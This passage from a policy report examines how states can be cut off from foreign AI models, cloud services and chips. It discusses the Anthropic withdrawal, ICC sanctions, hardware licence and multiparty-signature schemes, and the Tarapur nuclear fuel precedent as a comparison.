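Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers who bought through a large cloud company also lost access, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic and the models became unavailable on every platform at once.

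On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. On 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Washington had published no criteria for the restriction and at first made no exception for allies.

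Anthropic's cut-off was broad partly because the company knew too little about its users. If it had verified each user's nationality, it could have refused only foreigners, and the American government could have exempted users such as British hospitals from the first day. Identifying users would have protected a trusted ally, but it would also have made it easier to exclude a country in a dispute with Washington. An ally that wants future exceptions may therefore have to let American companies identify its users.

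### European buyers' two sets of remedies

European customers had worried about American access to their data long before these events. The usual technical answer is for the customer to encrypt its files before storing them with the cloud company, and to keep the key in its own equipment or with a third party. If an American court then orders the cloud company to hand over the files, the court gets unreadable text. The protection is weaker while a program is using the data, because most software has to decrypt it first. The sealed hardware used in confidential computing can reduce this weakness.

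On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, under oath. He said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent, but added that this had never happened. The question concerned only the objection to being watched, and even a firm guarantee would not have addressed whether the service could be cut off.

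Microsoft had addressed that worry six weeks earlier, in its European digital commitments of 30 April 2025. It promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with the European Commission and national governments. A board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. If Microsoft had to stop anyway, European partners would keep the service running with backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. The backup plan resembles code escrow, in which someone holds a copy of a supplier's source code for the customer in case the supplier can no longer provide the product.

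Even in 2026, a question about being cut off could still get an answer about being watched. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, asked Milward how the country could reduce the risk that Washington would use its power over cloud services. Milward replied in part that customers can add their own encryption. Encryption protects the contents of a government's files, but a government that has lost its cloud service may be unable to reach them. When Byrne asked again, Milward addressed continuity of service. He mentioned Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected for a time for certain types of work, as well as lawsuits and contractual commitments.

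### Promises that an American order could override

The sanctions order against the ICC is a hard test of these promises, because its terms are public and a president could use the same emergency law against others.

| Promise | Complaint | Effect of a US order like the ICC one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer holds the encryption key | Observation | Microsoft has no key to hand over |
| Microsoft fights a suspension in court | Cut-off | Microsoft must stop unless a judge intervenes first |
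| European nationals oversee the data centres | Mainly cut-off | Their companies must obey as subsidiaries of an American one |
| A European company runs the service | Both | The ban on Americans does not cover it, but it could face sanctions itself |
| Partners can use code stored in Switzerland | Cut-off | Doubtful if Microsoft still has to release the code |
| The software runs on the customer's premises | Both | It can go on for a time, but Microsoft's support must end |

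The promise to sue has some value. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the ICC, sued the US government and won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025, three months after the order. Anyone else at the court who wanted the same protection had to bring a separate case. But a customer needs a judge to act within hours or days. Microsoft's pledge, made to European governments about cloud operations in Europe, also did not clearly cover the cases that made people want one, because Khan was an individual at an international court and Nayara was an Indian company.

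A local operator is a stronger safeguard if it is willing to take the risk. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its ICC contracts as IT firms feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). Washington sanctioned the court as an institution more than two weeks later. Dutch ownership and premises did not keep the service going, because the clause on "technological support" lets Washington threaten companies it does not control. A national government would be a more valuable customer than the ICC, and European companies might keep serving it for longer.

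Whether code escrow works depends on when the partner gets the code. Once a crisis has begun, an order could forbid Microsoft to release it, and the ICC order also bans transactions meant to evade it. A partner that already had a working copy, and staff who had practised building the software from it, would be much harder to stop. But the copy would age, and the partner would have to find and fix security flaws in a huge body of code written by others. Washington could also threaten the partner as it could any other foreign supplier.

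European governments have weighed these risks differently. In June 2025 a member of Parliament asked the British government how it would prevent foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing public-sector software. The reply cited Microsoft's denial of the Khan story (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). The Netherlands is testing an alternative to Microsoft built on the open-source system NixOS, with a first release expected at the end of 2027 (Haslam, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*, 2026). Switzerland began a trial of openDesk in September 2026. *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* (Kobie, 2026) attributes the trial to concerns about sovereignty and resilience.

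### Woodward and Rogoyski on revocable access

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, draw a general argument from the Anthropic case:

1. The best AI models are becoming important to attacks on computer networks, and to defence against them.
2. The governments of the United States and China can withdraw those models from other countries within days.
3. Attackers will keep comparable tools, because they can use models with published weights or misuse ordinary commercial accounts. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.)
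4. Nearly every other country would find it too expensive to train its own leading models.
5. Such a country should therefore negotiate for assured access and keep a model it can run at home.

The first step of the argument is the least secure. The paper cites the British National Cyber Security Centre, which found that by early 2026 the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, while those of eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. But it concedes that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, and it calls the danger "prospective rather than immediate". It describes interrupted work in June 2026 but no attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access to a model. The case clearly shows that access can be revoked, but it is weaker evidence that 19 days without access endangered anyone.

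They also consider whether the withdrawal was an aberration, given that Washington relaxed it within weeks, and answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it. The ICC sanctions offer some support, since they grew from one prosecutor to a whole institution in twenty months, although they rest on a different law. The harm to the United States is a better reason to doubt that the episode will be repeated in the same form, because Anthropic lost its American users as well and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Milward made a similar argument about Microsoft when he told MPs that a company which willingly cut off its customers would soon have no business. His argument is sensible for voluntary withdrawals, but Anthropic did not act willingly.

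Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running capable models on domestic infrastructure as a fallback would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. By comparison, training one leading model could cost one to three billion by late 2027. They advise governments to store the model weights themselves, since a foreign government can close a download site as easily as a chat service. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many countries regard as their fallback.

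One possible substitute for a withdrawn American model is Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a joint British and American test, it broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. A government that switched to such a model would still lose some capability.

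### From services to installed chips

An email account and an online AI model are services that the supplier provides continuously, usually on machines it owns or rents, so an order to stop providing them takes effect as soon as the supplier obeys. If Washington forbade Nvidia to deal with a company in the host state, Nvidia would have to stop sending it chips, repairs and updates, but the order would not halt chips the company had already bought and was running. Woodward and Rogoyski's fallback, a stored model on domestic machines, depends on this difference. It works only if the machines keep running when the supplier state objects, so it would fail if their chips needed licences from abroad.

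Suppose a host state has 10,000 American chips on its soil. A national company owns 5,000 of them and an American cloud company owns the rest. All the chips run an American model. Washington then issues one order that covers both the model and the cloud service.

The cloud company's 5,000 chips stop serving local customers that day, although they are still in the country and working. The national company's 5,000 chips lose the American model, at the latest when they next restart and need a decryption key from its developer. They can then run another model, such as Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 chips for each copy, so 5,000 chips could hold up to 78 copies. But the national company must already have the weights and the staff to use them. If it has never tried the replacement, it would have to learn how to run it during the first weeks of a crisis.

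The software cases closely resemble the position of chips owned by an American cloud company, such as Oracle's in the UAE. The ICC order shows how an American sanction can reach a company's foreign branches and subsidiaries. For chips that the host owns, the cases are weak evidence that the chips could suddenly stop working, but better evidence about how the remaining links to the supplier could be cut. Nvidia, for example, could refuse a customer the access key for its attestation service as abruptly as Microsoft suspended Nayara's services.

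Losing software does harm sooner than losing the supply of new chips, but it can be easier to recover from. Khan, Nayara and Anthropic's customers lost service at once. Khan then found another email provider, and the ICC found another office suite. A host that could no longer buy American chips would notice little until it needed replacements, and it might then find none as good. The CNAS index of national AI programmes, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and that in four out of five of those projects the partner was American. It concluded that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another layer of American technology.

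The evidence on governments' willingness to cut off users in friendly countries applies almost as well to chips, because it concerns law and politics rather than engineering. The department that licenses chip exports issued the Anthropic order under the same statute it uses for chips, and the order affected allies without warning. Sanctions could disrupt more of a data centre's operations than an export ban does. If the US government sanctioned the company that owned the chips, the company's European repair firm and Asian suppliers of cooling parts would face the same choice as ProcoliX.

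## Guarantees against being cut off

A host state that owns its chips has several ways to keep them running through a dispute. It can block a remote stop command by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks, though a thief could do the same. If the chips stop working unless their authorisation is renewed, the host's protection depends on who can sign the renewal. Its protection against a supplier's leverage depends on whether it can get chips, repairs and updates elsewhere.

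### Keys held by the host

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are proposed security processors, sealed in with an AI chip, that would check or enforce rules about the chip's use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a chip could require a licence from the government of the country where its owner is supposed to use it. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), leaves open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

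If the host's own government signs the licences, nobody abroad can let them lapse. This answers the objection about expiry and removes the need for a stop command from outside, but the supplier state gives up the power to punish the host through chips it has already sold. It keeps some protection against theft. If smugglers took 200 chips from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, for example, Malaysia could refuse to renew the chips' licences. But if Malaysian officials were helping the smugglers, Washington could not withhold the licences itself. O'Gara and colleagues recommend licences especially for countries with a heightened risk of theft or re-export, and Washington would least want to trust those governments with a signing key. Aarne and Petrie add that any government with such a key could abuse it against its own companies and citizens.

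If either signature were enough to renew, a second key in California would not harm the host, because its holder could only keep chips running. The danger is that the vendor might use a firmware update to replace the host's key, unless the key is built into the chip's circuits. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. The same arrangement would let each host hold a key that works only on its own chips.

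Where the host cannot get a key, a longer licence term at least buys time, for the host and for thieves alike.

### Firmware that the host can inspect and freeze

A host-held key gives little protection if the supplier can rewrite the firmware that checks it. Aarne and Petrie favour open designs, such as OpenTitan, a publicly available security chip design that foreign experts can study. For new designs, they suggest that engineers from rival states justify each choice to one another, because a review of the finished product can miss a subtle weakness. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

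They also propose testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had slipped a switch into 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000). If only 100 devices had the switch, the chance would be under 10 per cent. In either case, the testers would still have to recognise the switch in a device they had picked.

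A host that has inspected its chips' firmware will want to prevent changes to it. In one of Aarne and Petrie's variants, nobody can force an update, so owners install only those that benefit them. The supplier cannot then add a shutdown function or a tighter limit after the sale. This protects the host from being cut off by command or by expiry, as long as the original firmware allows neither. But the supplier also loses the ability to respond to dangers discovered later, or to fix a flaw that lets owners evade the rules.

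Their main proposal is instead for every firmware version to expire, for example after three months, and for the chip to lock down if its owner has not installed a newer one. A host that refused licences but accepted such firmware would in effect have accepted an expiring licence.

Another proposal would have two rival blocs each supply a security processor, with the device locking down if the two outputs differ. Neither bloc could use a hidden flaw in its own processor to break the rules. But either could trigger a lockdown by changing its processor's output, so a host worried about being cut off would have to worry about both suppliers.

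### Four signatures out of five

If neither the host nor the supplier trusts the other with the key, several states could share it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that make advanced chips, and lists multiparty control among the features they could require. This would allow a large training run to begin only with cryptographic signatures from several parties. States could use the same method for renewing licences or ordering a shutdown, with very different effects.

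Suppose that n parties hold keys and k of them must sign. If they are signing a renewal, the chips stop when fewer than k sign, so any n − k + 1 parties can stop them by withholding. If they are signing a shutdown order, it takes k parties to stop the chips. With five parties, the numbers are:

| Signatures required (k) | Parties that can stop the chips by withholding a renewal | Parties needed to order a shutdown |
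|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

(Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes that can block a decision as n − k, which is one too few. If one party in five refuses, the other four can still provide four signatures.)

Requiring signatures from four of five governments is a strong safeguard against a shutdown order, because four governments have to agree. But if the chips need a signed renewal to keep running, the same rule lets any two governments stop them by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures makes a shutdown order as hard as possible to issue, but it also lets any single government stop the chips by refusing to renew.

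What happens if nobody acts matters more than the number of signatories. With k = 3, three governments can stop the chips under either rule. Under the shutdown rule they have to sign an order and take responsibility for it, but under the renewal rule they only have to do nothing, perhaps because an office has closed or they are arguing about something else.

The two rules have different effects when offices are unable to sign. Suppose each of the five offices independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to sign on the day. A renewal that needs four signatures would then fail about once in 44 attempts, or roughly once every three and a half to four years with monthly licences. Under the shutdown rule, the same absences would never stop a chip, but they would block about one justified shutdown in 44.

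The default also affects how many other parties' support a host needs. If the host is one of the five parties and renewal takes four signatures, it must win over three others to keep its chips running. If shutdown takes four signatures instead, the host needs only one other party to join it in refusing. Many hosts would have no key, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one as a bloc.

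A shutdown order cannot reach an isolated chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to keep expiring licences but make them hard to use against a host. A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. The supplier state would give up a great deal, because any other signatory could license smuggled chips. If China were a signatory, the scheme would not keep any chips out of China.

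They propose a similar rule for expiring firmware. All the parties would have to approve a new version, but any one party's signature could extend the old one. A party could then agree to a stricter version while secretly extending the looser one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions would prevent this, but with only three parties, any two could refuse to extend the third's firmware unless it met their demands.

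An expired chip could also keep a permanent minimum level of function instead of locking down. Small clusters could run anything, and large ones could keep running work that the authorities had previously approved, such as answering questions with a model known to be safe. A hospital could then keep using its AI model during a dispute that stopped a large training run. The supplier could no longer threaten essential services but would still have power over the most advanced development. Aarne and Petrie concede that this would be hard to support in early versions of the technology.

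Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as "speculative" because no prototype exists. His open questions include what should happen by default when a signatory does not respond.

### Promises, stocks and other suppliers

Against leverage, legal and material remedies work better than cryptography.

| Remedy | Form of cut-off it answers | What the supplier state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Supply treaty | Leverage, and expiry if it promises renewals | The freedom to refuse later orders, while it keeps its word |
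| Financial penalty | Any of the three, by making it costlier | Money, but no power |
| Firmware code and signing key in escrow | Leverage over updates | Sole control of updates to those chips |
| Spare chips and parts | Leverage, for a time | A quick effect |
| A second supplier | Leverage | The power to deny chips alone |
| Domestic chips | All three | Nearly all its power |

A penalty clause in a contract with Nvidia would be weak protection, since an American order can override contracts, as the sanctions on the ICC did. Money deposited in a third country would be safer, although Washington might decide it was worth losing. If one key signs the firmware for every chip of the same model, a supplier will not want to place that key in escrow with a neutral party for the sake of one customer. It might agree if each country's chips had their own key.

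Second suppliers are scarce because China is the main alternative source of AI chips. G42 cut its Chinese ties to get American chips, so a host that adds a second supplier can lose the first. Domestic production is slower still, but governments have paid for that sort of independence before, and Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as an example. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

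A treaty avoids that expense only if someone can enforce it. No foreign court can make the Commerce Department grant an export licence, so the promise is about as strong as the host's ability to retaliate. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to use their own economic strengths in the negotiations, and mention Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of chipmaking machines. Most hosts have nothing comparable. They could, however, withdraw their cooperation with location checks and inspections if Washington stopped supplying them, which would give Washington a reason to keep its promise. India once had similar leverage over the United States in a dispute about nuclear fuel.

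### The fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, summarised the terms in an April 1981 parliamentary debate, printed as the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). The agreement ran for 30 years and required India to use only American enriched uranium at Tarapur, under safeguards (inspections and accounting checks to ensure that nobody diverts the material to weapons). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over these checks in 1971.

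India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that made fuel sales conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, not just the one receiving the fuel. India objected that a domestic law could not change an existing agreement that had the force of a treaty. President Carter overrode the American nuclear regulator to approve two more shipments. The House voted to block them, but a similar motion failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 48. After 1980 the law cut off all American nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

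India had asked for an assurance of uninterrupted fuel supply. According to Rao, the United States formally replied that the agreement made such an assurance unnecessary, but told India informally that fuel would be hard to get. In April 1981 the American side suggested "an amicable termination".

India had leverage over Washington because it could extract plutonium from the spent American fuel. An opposition member read out testimony that Warren Christopher, the US deputy secretary of state, had given Congress the previous June. Christopher had warned that if the shipments stopped, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might reprocess the fuel. This argument helped win two more shipments but did not save the agreement.

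Inspections did not protect India's fuel supply either. IAEA safeguards were in force at Tarapur throughout, but they only check what a country does with nuclear material and do not oblige anyone to sell it any. India also had less to lose than it might have, because its other nuclear power stations were of different designs and did not need enriched uranium, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai had told the Lok Sabha (1978).

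France kept the Tarapur reactors running by supplying fuel under the terms of the American agreement until 1995, when it too began to demand safeguards at all sites. China and then Russia supplied fuel later. But France may not have been independent of Washington. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argued in the 1980s that India had breached the agreement by claiming a future right to use the plutonium freely, and that Washington could therefore suspend deliveries "through France, its delegee". French fuel also did not make up for the lack of American spare parts. Business India (1993) reported that an embargo on these had reduced each reactor from 210 megawatts to 160.

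When the United States and India resumed nuclear cooperation in 2008, India obtained four assurances about fuel. They included American support for a strategic reserve and a promise to convene other supplier countries if deliveries stopped. President Bush told Congress that these were "political commitments" and not "legally binding". The State Department added that they covered only interruptions that were not India's fault, so they would not apply after another nuclear test, which was the most likely reason for Washington to cut off supply. The 2006 law that allowed the deal also called for the United States to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if it stopped its own exports.

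### A reserve that nobody has used

The IAEA's fuel bank goes further than a promise because it holds uranium outside the supplier's control. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and says this could power a large city for three years. The American investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million on condition that governments provided another $100 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) lists the United States, the European Union and the UAE among the donors.

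The IAEA's fuel bank is a last resort for a country that exceptional circumstances have cut off from every other source. To buy from it, a country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. A country that accepts inspections can still lose its commercial supplier, but it must accept them to use the bank. India, which has never put all its nuclear material under safeguards, would not qualify. It voted for the bank anyway, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

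Other governments were more suspicious. In 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board refused to support anything that might endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to develop their own nuclear fuel cycle (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty*, 2009). The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had stressed that nobody would give up any rights (Arms Control Today, *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*). That November, the board approved a similar Russian reserve, though eight countries, including Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, voted against it (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*).

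The text for the IAEA's own fuel bank stated that countries' right to produce fuel "shall remain intact", according to an Associated Press report in Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. The board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan stayed away (AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank*, 2010). Argentina and Brazil, which enrich uranium themselves, presumably feared that a guaranteed supply would lead richer countries to ask why anyone else needed to make fuel. A host state with plans for its own chips might be equally wary of a generous American guarantee.

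The bank opened in October 2019, nearly nine years after the vote. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported that no country had asked for any of its uranium. The bank is therefore untested, but the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed, because a good reserve may discourage the cut-offs it insures against. Trend pointed out that a country receiving the uranium would have no guarantee that anyone would turn it into fuel rods.

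### Where uranium differs from chips

India's reactors at Tarapur needed regular deliveries of fuel from abroad to keep running. A chip that needs no licence to run can keep computing without anything more from its supplier, so in that respect its owner is better off than India was. An expiring licence would remove this advantage, because the chip would then depend on regular licence renewals from abroad.

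Stocks of chips are harder to build than stocks of uranium, because a stored chip falls further behind newer ones every year, while uranium in a sealed cylinder keeps for decades. At the $25,000 per chip that Burga's proposal implies, a reserve of 10,000 chips would cost about $250 million, compared with about $150 million for the whole fuel bank. Replacing the chips every four years would cost over $60 million a year. Unlike uranium, the reserve could cover its costs by doing paid work until a member state needed it, provided that customers accepted losing access at short notice.

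The uranium market had several sellers willing to disagree with Washington, while advanced chips have fewer. A neutral reserve of Nvidia chips would still need Nvidia's firmware and drivers, just as stored uranium must still be made into fuel rods, but the problem would be bigger for chips. Nuclear buyers could also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but no treaty recognises a right to AI chips.

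### The case for keeping a shutdown power

Any guarantee against being cut off protects a reckless host as well as an honest one. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which would prevent anyone from training an AI system with more than an agreed amount of computing. They cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They want to make such training technically infeasible as well as illegal, through hardware limits, expiring licences and a chip registry. If they are right about the danger, a country with chips that nobody can stop could defeat the whole arrangement, leaving other governments with only sanctions or force. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware is not ready and that the political will may not exist.

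A shutdown power could also serve countries other than the supplier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, countries that had fallen behind could make the leaders slow down or share their technology. They think it could also build trust. If a government said that some of its chips had gone missing, the other parties to an agreement could refuse to license those chips and worry less about whether it was lying. But they warn that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the licensing system could refuse to sign renewals for everyone else's.

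Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that the chips enforce with agreements that the chips only help to verify. In their model of two rival blocs, breaking an agreement pays if

U × (1 − p) × w > 1

where U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance of winning for the side that cheats first. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating pays only if w is above 74 per cent. If the other side can detect cheating quickly and its own chips are free to respond, w stays close to 50 per cent. Under enforced rules, a successful cheat would face a rival whose chips were still locked. They conclude that verification alone would probably make for a more stable agreement.

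That conclusion favours a bargain in which host states accept monitoring and supplier states give up the power to stop chips. But the conclusion depends heavily on the model's inputs. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. The model also leaves out smugglers and small states, which might cheat with no hope of winning a race. When a verification agreement collapses, every party still has unrestricted chips and can start forbidden training the same day.

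A supplier state could keep a narrower power. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for AI research from chips that run finished models, with a veto over the use of the first group and a permanent minimum of computing power from the second. A host's banks and hospitals could then rely on their chips during any dispute, while other governments could still block a dangerous training run. The host would have to accept that its own AI developers needed foreign consent, and somebody would have to check that the host was not using the second group of chips for research.
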